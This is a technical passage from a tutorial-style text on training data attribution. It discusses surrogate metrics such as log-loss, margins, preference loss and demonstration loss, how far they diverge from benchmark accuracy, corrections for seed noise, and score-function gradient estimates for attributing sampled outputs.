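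Park and colleagues checked TRAK's log-odds ranking directly against accuracy. They used mT5-small, a small language model, fine-tuned on short texts that state facts, and tested it on 50 questions it had answered correctly. Retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on those questions by 34%, compared with 10% when they removed the texts most similar in wording and 12% when they removed those labelled as stating the fact. The surrogate therefore found data that matter for accuracy, but the experiment didn't compare it with other surrogates.

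Later work has mostly followed them for classifiers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the theory allows any measurement function but some work better in practice. It uses the log-odds for its image and other classification models. The choice is harder for language models, and for GPT-2 the paper uses the training loss.

### Long answers

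A benchmark question may have many correct answers, but log-loss is computed on one particular text. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.30, "It is Paris" with probability 0.40, and something wrong otherwise. Training data that shift the first two probabilities to 0.60 and 0.10 cut the log-loss on the reference "Paris" by 0.69, but accuracy stays at 70% because the model has only learned the answer key's style. Where the acceptable wordings can be listed, one can instead use the log of their total probability, which doesn't change when probability shifts between correct wordings. This isn't possible for essays or computer programs, because no such list exists.

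Long answers add a separate problem, because log-loss sums the losses of all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right. For example, a 40-token answer might contain 39 tokens of phrasing, each with probability 0.80, and one number that the scorer checks, with probability 0.30. Data that improve only the phrasing, to 0.84 per token, lower the log-loss by 1.90, while data that improve only the number, to 0.60, lower it by 0.69. Measured by log-loss, the phrasing data contribute almost three times as much, although only the data that improve the number can change the score.

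None of the other surrogates solves this automatically. The probability of the whole answer starts at about one in 20,000, so this question would contribute almost nothing to a benchmark average compared with questions that have short reference answers. For language models, Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of each token. In this example the sum widens the gap, to 10.6 for the phrasing data and 1.25 for the number, because log-odds give full weight to tokens the model already gets right. Their own task avoided this problem because the model had to fill in only the missing subject or object of a sentence.

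Exact match under greedy decoding has a more faithful surrogate. The model reproduces the reference exactly when every reference token beats its best rival, given the reference tokens before it. The smallest token margin therefore decides the score, and a smooth version of that minimum is

$$-\tau\log\sum_t e^{-m_t/\tau},$$

where $m_t$ is the margin of token $t$. Its gradient concentrates on the tokens that are wrong or nearly wrong. If a scorer reads only the final number, one can instead measure the loss on that number alone. The number's probability then depends on the reasoning text placed before it, and the reference solution's reasoning may look nothing like the model's own.

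A plain log-loss can be a good enough surrogate to improve a metric. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code. They scored each piece of training data by taking one training step on it and measuring how much the loss fell on a set of solved programming problems. Measuring actual success would have meant running billions of programs, and they argue that running code often doesn't detect the effect of a single sample. Their setup had no reference solutions for HumanEval, one of their benchmarks, so they generated some.

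The loss tracked pass@1, accuracy and exact match across saved checkpoints. This is fairly weak support, because nearly every metric improves during training, and two metrics that improve together can still lead to different choices of data. Xing and colleagues also continued training on the highest-scoring data and found that the practical metrics improved, which is a more relevant test. The useful data differed a lot between programming tasks, so a reference set for Python problems is a risky surrogate for success at database queries.

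Long texts are also a problem on the training side of the formula. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. The informative part of a document was often a few tokens, which the model had learned to predict confidently. Because log-loss gradients carry the factor $1-p$, the gradients for these tokens had shrunk almost to zero. In one demanding setting, with 50 documents per fact and many misleading lookalikes, plain gradient similarity placed only 1% of the right documents at the top of its ranking. Using log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens gave 30%, and doing both gave 100%.

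Their test answers were single tokens, and for a single token the switch multiplies every document's score by the same number. The gain therefore came entirely from applying the switch to the training documents, and it doesn't show that log-odds are a better surrogate for the metric. On a separate benchmark, the same switch improved retraining-test results by up to 4.9 times. Park and colleagues had found the opposite on a two-class image task, where keeping the factor $1-p$ for training examples substantially improved the LDS. The influence formula includes this factor because it is part of the gradient of the training loss. A plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that the factor lowers the scores of text the model learned from early in training, and that this matters more for facts spread through documents than for labelled images. Whether to keep the factor for training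 examples is a setting to test separately from the surrogate.

### A better answer and a worse one

A preference loss asks only that the model favour a better answer $y_w$ over a worse one $y_l$. The best-known version comes from DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method for training models on such pairs. It compares the current model with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l))$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its gradient as

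$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor in front is largest when the model has moved towards the worse answer, so the loss gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. If the current model is its own reference, the factor is $\beta/2$ for every pair. The rest of the expression is the gradient of the difference between two log-probabilities. On a two-option question, this difference is the margin.

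The subtraction is useful for long answers because any tokens that the two answers share at the start cancel exactly. In the 40-token example, if the worse answer has the same phrasing and differs only in a final number, the preference loss depends only on that number, so data get no credit for improving the phrasing. The cancellation is incomplete when the answers diverge early, because the model then predicts even identical later words from different contexts.

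Several methods for selecting instruction-tuning data use this surrogate. *ROSE* (2025) replaces the usual loss on reference answers with a preference loss on a few validation pairs, and selects training examples whose influence lowers it. *ProDS* (2025) builds its pairs using GPT-4 as a judge, which scores two responses to each validation instruction to decide which is better. It then compares the preference gradient with the gradient of each training example, compressed to 8,192 numbers. This provides a smooth target even though the judge has no gradient, and the judge scores only the validation responses, however large the training set is.

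The surrogate reflects any difference between the two answers, including length, as a judge's score does. It can also improve without any change in the metric, because the model may make both answers less likely and write a third kind instead. Drawing both answers from the model's own outputs reduces that risk. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that influence scores computed with a DPO loss may overfit the validation set. This is a serious concern with only a few pairs, and repeating the ranking with a second set would show how much it depends on the choice of pairs. For behaviour that is hard to capture in pairs, a direction in the model's internal activations can serve as the smooth target, as in the work of Kowal and colleagues.

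### Demonstrations in place of robot success

Measuring a robot's success takes many physical attempts. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, needed a surrogate to pick, from large collections of robot demonstrations, those that would help with one particular task. They used the policy's loss on a small set $D$ of held-out expert demonstrations of that task,

$$\widehat{M}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} L\big(\pi(s),a\big),$$

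where $a$ is the expert's action in state $s$ and $L$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from copying it. This is the log-loss of a reference answer again, with the expert's action in the place of the text, and it has the same weaknesses. A robot can succeed by other movements than the expert's, and most moments in a demonstration matter little. For one set of experiments, Dass and colleagues counted the states just before a grasp twice, and the selected data improved significantly. Anyone who knows which steps decide success can weight a surrogate in this way.

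They also tested the surrogate against the real metric, which few of these studies do. On a simulated pick-and-place task, they ranked the training data in three ways. They fitted one linear datamodel to the success rates of many retrained policies, fitted another to the surrogate, and differentiated the surrogate through the training run, as MAGIC does. For each ranking, they trained a policy on the top 10% of the data and measured its true success rate. Fitting the datamodel to the surrogate instead of real success lowered that rate marginally, and the gradient method lowered it slightly further. The selected data still gave about seven times the success rate of training on all the data. In all four tasks where they compared the two targets, using the surrogate lowered success only slightly.

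Even a rough surrogate could separate good data from bad in these tasks, because the pool mixed scripted expert demonstrations with about three times as many steps from a learning agent that succeeded only 21% of the time. LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, provided a harder test because few of the 4,500 human demonstrations used were plainly bad. DataMIL averaged 37.8% success over ten tasks there, compared with 36.4% for the best method based on similarity to the target demonstrations and 27.7% for training on everything. It had the highest score on only two of the ten tasks, and results varied between seeds by several points, so the surrogate was at least as good as similarity but not clearly better.

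On real robots the gap was much wider, with average success of 61.0% against 40.0% for the best alternative. In one task the policy succeeded in 12 of 17 attempts, against 7 for the runner-up. Each result comes from a single training seed and 14 to 39 attempts, so the individual figures are uncertain, but luck alone is unlikely to explain an average lead of 21 points over four settings. The data came from many laboratories and robot types, and visual similarity is a poorer guide in such a mixture.

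The form of the loss also mattered. In the first simulated benchmark, the absolute difference between the actions worked better for the datamodel, while the negative log-probability of the expert's action worked well for the gradient method. A surrogate that works with one attribution method may therefore need retesting with another.

| Surrogate | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | One reference answer per question | Unlikely answers dominate the average, many wordings are correct, or few tokens decide the score |
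| Probability | The same | The reference is long, so its probability is close to zero |
| Log-odds or margin | The scores of the alternatives, and ideally one gradient per question | Averaging over questions gives credit for changes that correct no answer |
| Softened threshold | A margin and a chosen width | Too narrow a width ignores most questions, and too wide a one acts like an average margin |
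| Preference loss | A better and a worse answer to each prompt | The answers differ in style, the model writes neither of them, or there are too few pairs |
| Demonstration loss | Held-out expert demonstrations | Other ways of succeeding exist, or a few moments decide the outcome |

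## Measuring how far a surrogate's ranking departs from the metric's

Log-loss can rank training data in the wrong order for accuracy, as in the earlier two-question example. With little extra computation, we can use the retraining runs behind an LDS to measure how often this happens with a real model and benchmark.

### Three correlations from one set of models

The procedure extends the usual LDS by evaluating each retrained model with the target metric as well as the surrogate. As in any LDS, it attributes the surrogate and retrains models on random subsets of the training data. It flips the sign of any loss so that higher always means better. Each subset then has a summed attribution score, a surrogate value and a metric value, and the procedure computes the rank correlation between each pair of these quantities across subsets.

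In this section, $a$ is the correlation between attribution and surrogate, $b$ is the correlation between surrogate and metric, and $c$ is the correlation between attribution and metric. Only $c$ shows whether the attribution ranking predicts the metric.

Published LDS figures are usually values of $a$. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data and report an LDS of 0.97 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark usually scored by accuracy, but the output they predicted was the loss. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the training tokens behind a model's performance on a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. This is strong evidence that the attribution found the tokens that drive the loss, but it doesn't show how many answers changed.

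If the effects of training examples are additive, the Pearson correlation $b$ between surrogate and metric across random subsets of equal size matches the correlation between individual examples' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the metric. A low $b$ then means that the examples that improve the surrogate are often not the ones that improve the metric. This holds only for random subsets of one pool. The correlation can be very different across models that differ in size or architecture.

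A sensible share of the data to leave out is the share the user plans to remove, or a larger one if accuracy doesn't respond. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, MAGIC's LDS was close to 1 when 1% of the data was missing and fell as the share rose to 20%, because a linear prediction gets worse further from the original data. However, accuracy may barely change at 1%. For a single question under greedy decoding, every retrained model may give the same answer, which leaves $b$ and $c$ undefined, so the metric should normally be an average over many questions.

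### Why $a$ and $b$ do not determine $c$

It's tempting to skip $c$ and argue that the attribution predicts the loss, the loss tracks accuracy, and so the attribution predicts accuracy. This works only when both correlations are high. To see how high, convert each of the three lists to ranks, subtract its mean and scale it to length 1. The attribution, surrogate and metric become unit vectors $u$, $v$ and $m$, and each correlation is a dot product. Now split $u$ and $m$ into a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it:

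$$u = a\,v+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;p,\qquad m = b\,v+\sqrt{1-b^2}\;q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $v$. Multiplying out gives

$$c = u\cdot m = ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\,p\cdot q.$$

Since $p\cdot q$ can be anything from −1 to 1,

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; c\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

The quantity $p\cdot q$ is the correlation between the attribution's errors about the surrogate and the part of the metric that the surrogate misses. The values of $a$ and $b$ don't constrain it, so with $a=0.4$ and $b=0.6$, $c$ can lie anywhere from −0.49 to 0.97. If the two kinds of error are uncorrelated, $c$ equals $ab$, here 0.24. The bound also applies to correlations averaged over test questions, as long as all three averages cover the same questions.

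The errors can easily be related. Suppose the surrogate is the loss on long reference answers, and it equals 0.8 times phrasing plus 0.6 times correctness, where the two vary independently across the retrained models and are scaled to the same spread. If the metric is correctness alone, $b$ is 0.6. An attribution method that predicts phrasing perfectly and nothing else has a correlation of 0.8 with the surrogate and zero with the metric. A method that perfectly predicts only correctness has a correlation of 0.6 with the surrogate and 1 with the metric. Comparing the methods by LDS on the loss would therefore favor the first, even though its predictions are unrelated to the metric.

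In general, $c$ is certain to be positive only if $a^2+b^2>1$. The table applies this condition to Quirke and colleagues' results for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, which come from 50 test texts and 400 retrained models. Of the two methods not yet introduced, SOURCE approximates differentiation through training by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and Hessian as constant within each. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients heavily to handle very large datasets. All four LDS figures are for the loss. The values of $b$ are assumed for illustration because WikiText has no right answers to score.

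| Method | LDS on the loss ($a$) | Possible $c$ if $b=0.6$ | Possible $c$ if $b=0.9$ | $b$ needed to guarantee a positive $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.18 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | −0.51 to 0.97 | −0.05 to 0.75 | 0.92 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | −0.62 to 0.93 | −0.19 to 0.65 | 0.97 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | −0.68 to 0.90 | −0.26 to 0.59 | 0.98 |

The better the attribution method, the more the surrogate limits the result. With $b=0.6$, MAGIC's correlation with the metric can't exceed 0.74, and a perfect attribution of the surrogate would have a correlation of exactly 0.6. Anyone who has the compute to run MAGIC therefore has more to gain from a better surrogate than from a better attribution method. Raising $b$ to 0.9 increases MAGIC's worst-case correlation with the metric from 0.44 to 0.80.

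For the other three methods, $a$ and $b$ barely constrain $c$. It would reach its high upper limit only if the method's errors coincided with exactly what the loss misses, so the product $ab$ is a more plausible guess. For EK-FAC, $ab$ is 0.15 with the weaker surrogate and 0.23 with the stronger one. The attribution method is the main weakness here, and only measuring $c$ directly can show whether its ranking is useful.

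### Correcting for noise in the metric

A low $c$ can also come from differences between seeds, which no attribution can predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the subset's average outcome across seeds, and the variance of outcomes around that average. A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is the same for every method.

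If seed noise is independent of the data, the measured correlation is

$$c_{\text{measured}} = c\,\sqrt{r},\qquad r=\frac{\text{variance due to the data}}{\text{variance due to the data}+\text{variance due to the seed}}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the metric's reliability. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

Realistic seed noise can greatly lower the measured correlation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained billion-parameter models three times each and found standard deviations between seeds of up to 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. If the standard deviation is 2 points between seeds and 1 point between random subsets, then $r$ is $1/(1+4)=0.2$, and even a perfect attribution of accuracy would have a measured correlation of only 0.45. Averaging accuracy over several seeds per subset divides the noise variance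 by the number of seeds, which raises the ceiling to 0.58 with two seeds, 0.71 with four and 0.89 with sixteen.

Repeated seeds also provide an estimate of $r$, which equals the correlation between the accuracies from two seeds across the same subsets. An average over $k$ seeds has reliability $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. Dividing the measured correlation by the square root of this reliability corrects for the noise. With one seed and $r=0.2$, for example, a measured correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.56. The corrected value is uncertain when $r$ is small, so it's worth reporting the measured one too.

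With these noise levels and a budget of 400 runs, 200 subsets with two seeds each are a good compromise. They detect a weak correlation almost as well as 400 subsets with one seed each, and they also provide the estimate of $r$. Compared with 400 subsets, the ratio of signal to statistical error is about 9% lower with 200 subsets and 21% lower with 100 subsets and four seeds each.

Measuring the surrogate and the metric on the same trained model can inflate their correlation. A lucky seed can improve both the loss and the accuracy, which makes the surrogate appear to track the effect of the data better than it does. Taking the loss from one seed and the accuracy from the other removes this inflation.

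Averaging a model's score over its final checkpoints removes some of the noise without further training, but only the part that varies from step to step. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the variation in benchmark scores between the last few checkpoints of a single run correlates strongly with the variation between seeds ($R^2=0.82$) and between data orders (0.86). One model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints.

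Attributing one particular model doesn't require averaging over seeds, because every retraining run uses the same seed. If the metric uses sampled answers, drawing more of them reduces the remaining noise.

### What loss reveals about accuracy across models

Most published evidence on how loss relates to accuracy compares whole models trained with different methods or on different corpora. This evidence is easier to collect than evidence on whether loss and accuracy agree across training examples, but it is less relevant to attribution.

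In an appendix, *LESS* tracks validation loss and accuracy over the checkpoints of three fine-tuned models, Llama-2 at two sizes and Mistral-7B, and finds that lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy. The paper suggests that a different objective might select better data and notes that its derivation allows any objective in place of the loss, though that objective must have a gradient.

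More recent results conflict. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model for many passes over the same 75 million tokens, using a baseline configuration and seven others that altered the text or the prediction task. All seven altered versions had lower validation loss than the baseline and higher mean accuracy on five benchmarks. But loss tracked accuracy much less closely among the altered versions. The most accurate had only the fourth-lowest loss. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy works out at 0.59 across all eight configurations and 0.38 without the baseline.

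Chen and colleagues attribute this to noisy benchmarks, and their figures support this explanation. Mean accuracy ranged only from 41.0% for the baseline to 43.3% for the best configuration, and 2.0 of those 2.3 points come from one small benchmark, COPA, where accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. With eight models and this much noise, we can't tell from the data whether the loss tracks true accuracy closely or hardly at all.

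Loss looks like a much better surrogate in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data. When plotted against validation loss, mean accuracy on five benchmarks falls on a single curve for all the models. For harder tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), where small models score close to zero, the paper replaces accuracy with the loss on the correct response. The curve for those tests therefore shows only that validation loss predicts the loss on correct responses.

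The two results are compatible because a correlation depends on how widely the models differ. Suppose accuracy is a linear function of loss plus unexplained deviations with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the accuracies predicted from loss have a standard deviation of 10 points across a family of models, loss and accuracy correlate at 0.995. If the models differ only in which random part of the data is missing, and that standard deviation is half a point, the correlation is 0.45. Attribution is concerned with these small differences, so a close fit across model sizes is weak evidence about $b$.

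The choice of text on which to compute the loss may matter even more. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex first chose training settings by the loss on held-out training documents. But in a long trial, halving the batch size predicted to be near-optimal significantly improved ten of 59 benchmarks and worsened one. When Yandex compared model rankings, loss on the held-out documents agreed with mean benchmark score only 42% of the time. Agreement was 93% for loss on benchmark data, 87% for relevant web pages and 94% for selected code. These figures are somewhat inflated, since Yandex picked the code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks. Still, the gap is a good reason not to attribute the loss on general text when the target is a benchmark.

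However, even loss on relevant text doesn't always rank models as accuracy does. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a mean rank correlation with accuracy of 0.36. A weighted loss on worked solutions written by stronger models did no better, at 0.33. A learned combination of 80 statistics about how a model predicts the tokens of such solutions reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

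Some of the statistics in that combination, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable, are step functions and would need smoothing before an influence function could use them. Others, such as the entropy of the model's predictions, are already smooth. The combination's weights also come from accuracy scores across very different models, so they might not suit the small differences between models trained on subsets of one dataset.

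### Which smooth measure predicts accuracy best

Magnusson and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of smooth measures. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes and with three seeds, and asked how well small models predict which of two corpora will give the more accurate billion-parameter model. Their score, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs that the small models put in the right order, where 50% is chance. They averaged the large models' accuracy over three seeds to define the right order. For the small models they compared accuracy itself with four smooth measures on ten multiple-choice benchmarks:

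- the probability of the correct answer
- the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong
- the probability of the correct answer as a share of that total
- the margin, here the probability of the correct answer minus that of the likeliest wrong one.

With little compute, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability did at least as well as any other measure on most of the ten tasks, and did better on five. On two programming benchmarks, switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%.

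Total probability works surprisingly well, given that it contains no information about which answer is right. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects exposure to the subject. A corpus with more science makes all the answers to a science question more probable, including the wrong ones. This is useful for choosing between corpora, but if total probability were used as a surrogate for attribution, it would probably favour documents on the right topic whether or not they teach the right answer.

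The order changed once the small models were within a factor of ten of the large models' compute. Accuracy, the margin and the correct answer's share then tended to overtake the other two, which sometimes got worse. Attribution usually explains a model with retrained models of the same size, so the results in this range are more relevant to it. They support using surrogates that penalise wrong answers, which agrees with the argument for the margin in image classification. Someone who computes attributions on a much smaller stand-in model has more reason to use the plain probability.

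Decision accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance with every measure. It rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also changed the target, asking which corpus would give the large model a higher probability of the correct answer. A smooth measure can therefore be very predictable without predicting benchmark accuracy, which is the difference between $a$ and $c$ in another setting.

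### Agreement across training examples

Direct evidence on training examples is scarcer. In robot experiments, Dass and colleagues fitted one datamodel to a surrogate and another to real success rates. These experiments are among the few to isolate the error introduced by the surrogate. Studies more often select data by its influence on a loss and then measure accuracy, which tests the attribution method and the surrogate together.

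Such tests have had mixed results. In the original LESS experiments, Llama-2-7B reached 50.2% accuracy on MMLU when trained on the selected 5% of the data, compared with 46.5% when trained on a random 5%. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 41.5% and 38.9%. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, and a different pool of instruction data.

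| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |

Neither gradient method beat random selection on any of the three benchmarks. RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations of texts and uses no loss gradients, beat random selection on two. The pool therefore contained better data than random selection picked, at least for MMLU, where the three random selections ranged only from 59.4 to 60.9.

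These accuracies don't identify the cause of the failure. The loss gradients may have poorly predicted which data would lower the loss, or the data may have lowered the loss without making more answers correct. Measuring the reference loss on the same fine-tuned models would distinguish the two. If the LESS-selected data gave a clearly lower loss than random data, the failure would come from the surrogate, and a better inverse Hessian would not help. This check needs only a handful of retraining runs, while an LDS needs hundreds, which Jiao and colleagues consider infeasible for larger language models.

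### When loss is the better guide

One argument for using loss is that accuracy is often too noisy to give a reliable ranking. If so, a ranking based on loss may predict true accuracy better than one based on measured accuracy. The programming results in DataDecide are a clear example, since small models' answer probabilities predicted large models' accuracy far better than the small models' own accuracy did.

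Heineman and colleagues extend the argument to 30 benchmarks. They compare a benchmark's signal, the relative spread of scores between models, with its noise, the relative variation between checkpoints. Replacing the usual score with the loss per byte of the correct answer raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming benchmark. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, rising from 46.0% to 76.7% on GSM8K. But their definition of decision accuracy applies the same measure to the small and the large models, so the improved figures show that loss on small models predicts loss on large ones. They do not show whether it also predicts the large models' accuracy on the benchmarks.

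Two seeds per subset are enough to tell whether loss or accuracy is the better guide to true accuracy on a particular benchmark. If the first seed's losses predict the second seed's accuracies better than the first seed's accuracies do, loss is the better guide at that level of noise. In the earlier example with $r=0.2$, accuracy from one seed has a correlation of 0.45 with true accuracy, so a loss with a correlation of 0.6 is preferable. Averaging accuracy over three seeds raises its correlation to 0.65, above that of the loss. Adding more seeds keeps reducing the noise in accuracy but can't correct a loss that mostly measures phrasing.

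## Estimating the metric's gradient from scored samples

When a model samples its answers, the score-function estimator can estimate the metric's gradient without a surrogate. However, the estimates are noisy, and some common ways of reducing the noise change the metric being explained.

### The derivation

For one prompt $x$, the expected score is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)$, where the sum runs over every output the model could produce. Its gradient is

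$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)\\
&= \sum_y s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

In the second line, the score of a given output is a constant because only the output's probability depends on the parameters. The third line uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which follows from the chain rule for the logarithm. The fourth applies the definition of an expectation. We can estimate this expectation by sampling outputs, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its score, and averaging the results. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so backpropagation can compute its gradient. The scorer doesn't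 need to be differentiable, so it can be a test suite or a person.

We can check this with the toy model from earlier sections. With a margin of 0.2 and temperature 1, it answers correctly with probability $p=0.55$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the margin is $1-p=0.45$ for the right answer and $-0.55$ for the wrong one. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0, so the expected product of score and derivative is $0.55\times0.45=0.248$. Multiplying this by the predicted fall in the margin, 0.36, gives a predicted fall in sampled accuracy of 0.089, which matches the earlier result.

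The second line of the derivation fails if the scorer depends on $\theta$, as when a model judges its own answers. The formula then leaves out the training data's effect on the judging. The formula also applies only to sampled outputs, not to greedy ones.

For a robot, the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how the world responds. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. Agia and colleagues can therefore estimate the gradient of a robot's success rate without a model of the physics.

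The score-function estimator is one of three families in the standard survey, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019). Another, the pathwise estimator, differentiates through the sampled result and usually has much lower variance, but it needs a differentiable path from the parameters to the score. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) built such a path by smoothing a simulated process for choosing which data to label. The resulting estimator was slightly biased but reached the same accuracy as the score-function estimator with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples. This smoothing required knowing every step of the process, which isn't possible for a judge behind a commercial interface, but the comparison shows how many samples a good surrogate can save.

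### From the gradient to a score for each training example

Putting the estimated gradient into the influence function gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(x,y)\,k(y,z)\big],\qquad k(y,z)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The number $k(y,z)$ is the ordinary influence of training example $z$ on the log-probability of output $y$. The rest of this section calls it the similarity between the two. A training example gets a high score if giving it more weight would make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. In practice the algorithm has five steps:

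1. Sample $K$ outputs for each prompt from the model under study.
2. Score every output.
3. Subtract a baseline from each score. Reinforcement-learning papers call the result the advantage.
4. Multiply each output's log-probability gradient by its centred score, and average over outputs and prompts. The result is a single query gradient.
5. Apply the inverse Hessian to the query gradient and compare it with the gradient of each training example.

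Because all these operations are linear, one can also compute the similarities first and weight them by the scores afterwards, as Agia and colleagues do. This takes more storage, but trying a second judge or a different threshold then requires only new scores. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for refining instruction data, instead sums the weighted gradients first, so each training example needs only one comparison per group of validation tasks.

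Software that expects a loss can use

$$\tilde L(\theta)=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K (s_i-b)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

with the outputs, scores and baseline $b$ held fixed. At the current parameters, its gradient is minus the estimated gradient of the expected score. MAGIC could therefore take it as its measurement function. The value of this loss isn't the metric, though. It can keep falling as the model makes an already unlikely bad output even less likely, which barely changes the expected score. A retraining test should therefore draw and score new outputs from each retrained model.

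### Why subtract a baseline

Setting every score to 1 in the derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged and adds no bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proves the same for each token separately, so the baseline for a token can depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on that token or anything after it.

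Wang and colleagues use the same identity to argue for on-policy outputs over reference answers as targets, because influence functions are reliable only for small parameter changes and an unweighted on-policy target produces, on average, no change. They found that continued training on data chosen with on-policy targets did move the parameters less. But the identity also means that unweighted on-policy gradients contain no information about which data matter, so averaging attributions over many sampled outputs without scores yields only noise.

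With a finite number of samples, the unweighted average isn't exactly zero, and the remainder can dominate a ranking. Suppose four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and there are two training examples, X and Y.

| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Similarity to X | Similarity to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
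| **Influence, raw scores** | | | **1.5** | **1.0** |
| **Influence, centred scores** | | | **0** | **0.75** |

X ranks first with raw scores, although it is just as similar to the failures as to the successes, but centring the scores gives X zero and ranks Y first. X's constant similarity of 3 is sampling noise. Its average similarity over all possible outputs, weighted by their probability, must be zero, so some outputs must have negative similarities to X, and the four samples missed them. Another four samples could just as easily have ranked X last.

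The baseline in this example is the mean of all four scores, including the score it is subtracted from. This creates a small dependence between the baseline and the output. To find its effect, let $b_i$ be the mean of the other $K-1$ scores. The group mean is $\bar s=\frac1K\big(s_i+(K-1)b_i\big)$, and therefore

$$s_i-\bar s=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(s_i-b_i).$$

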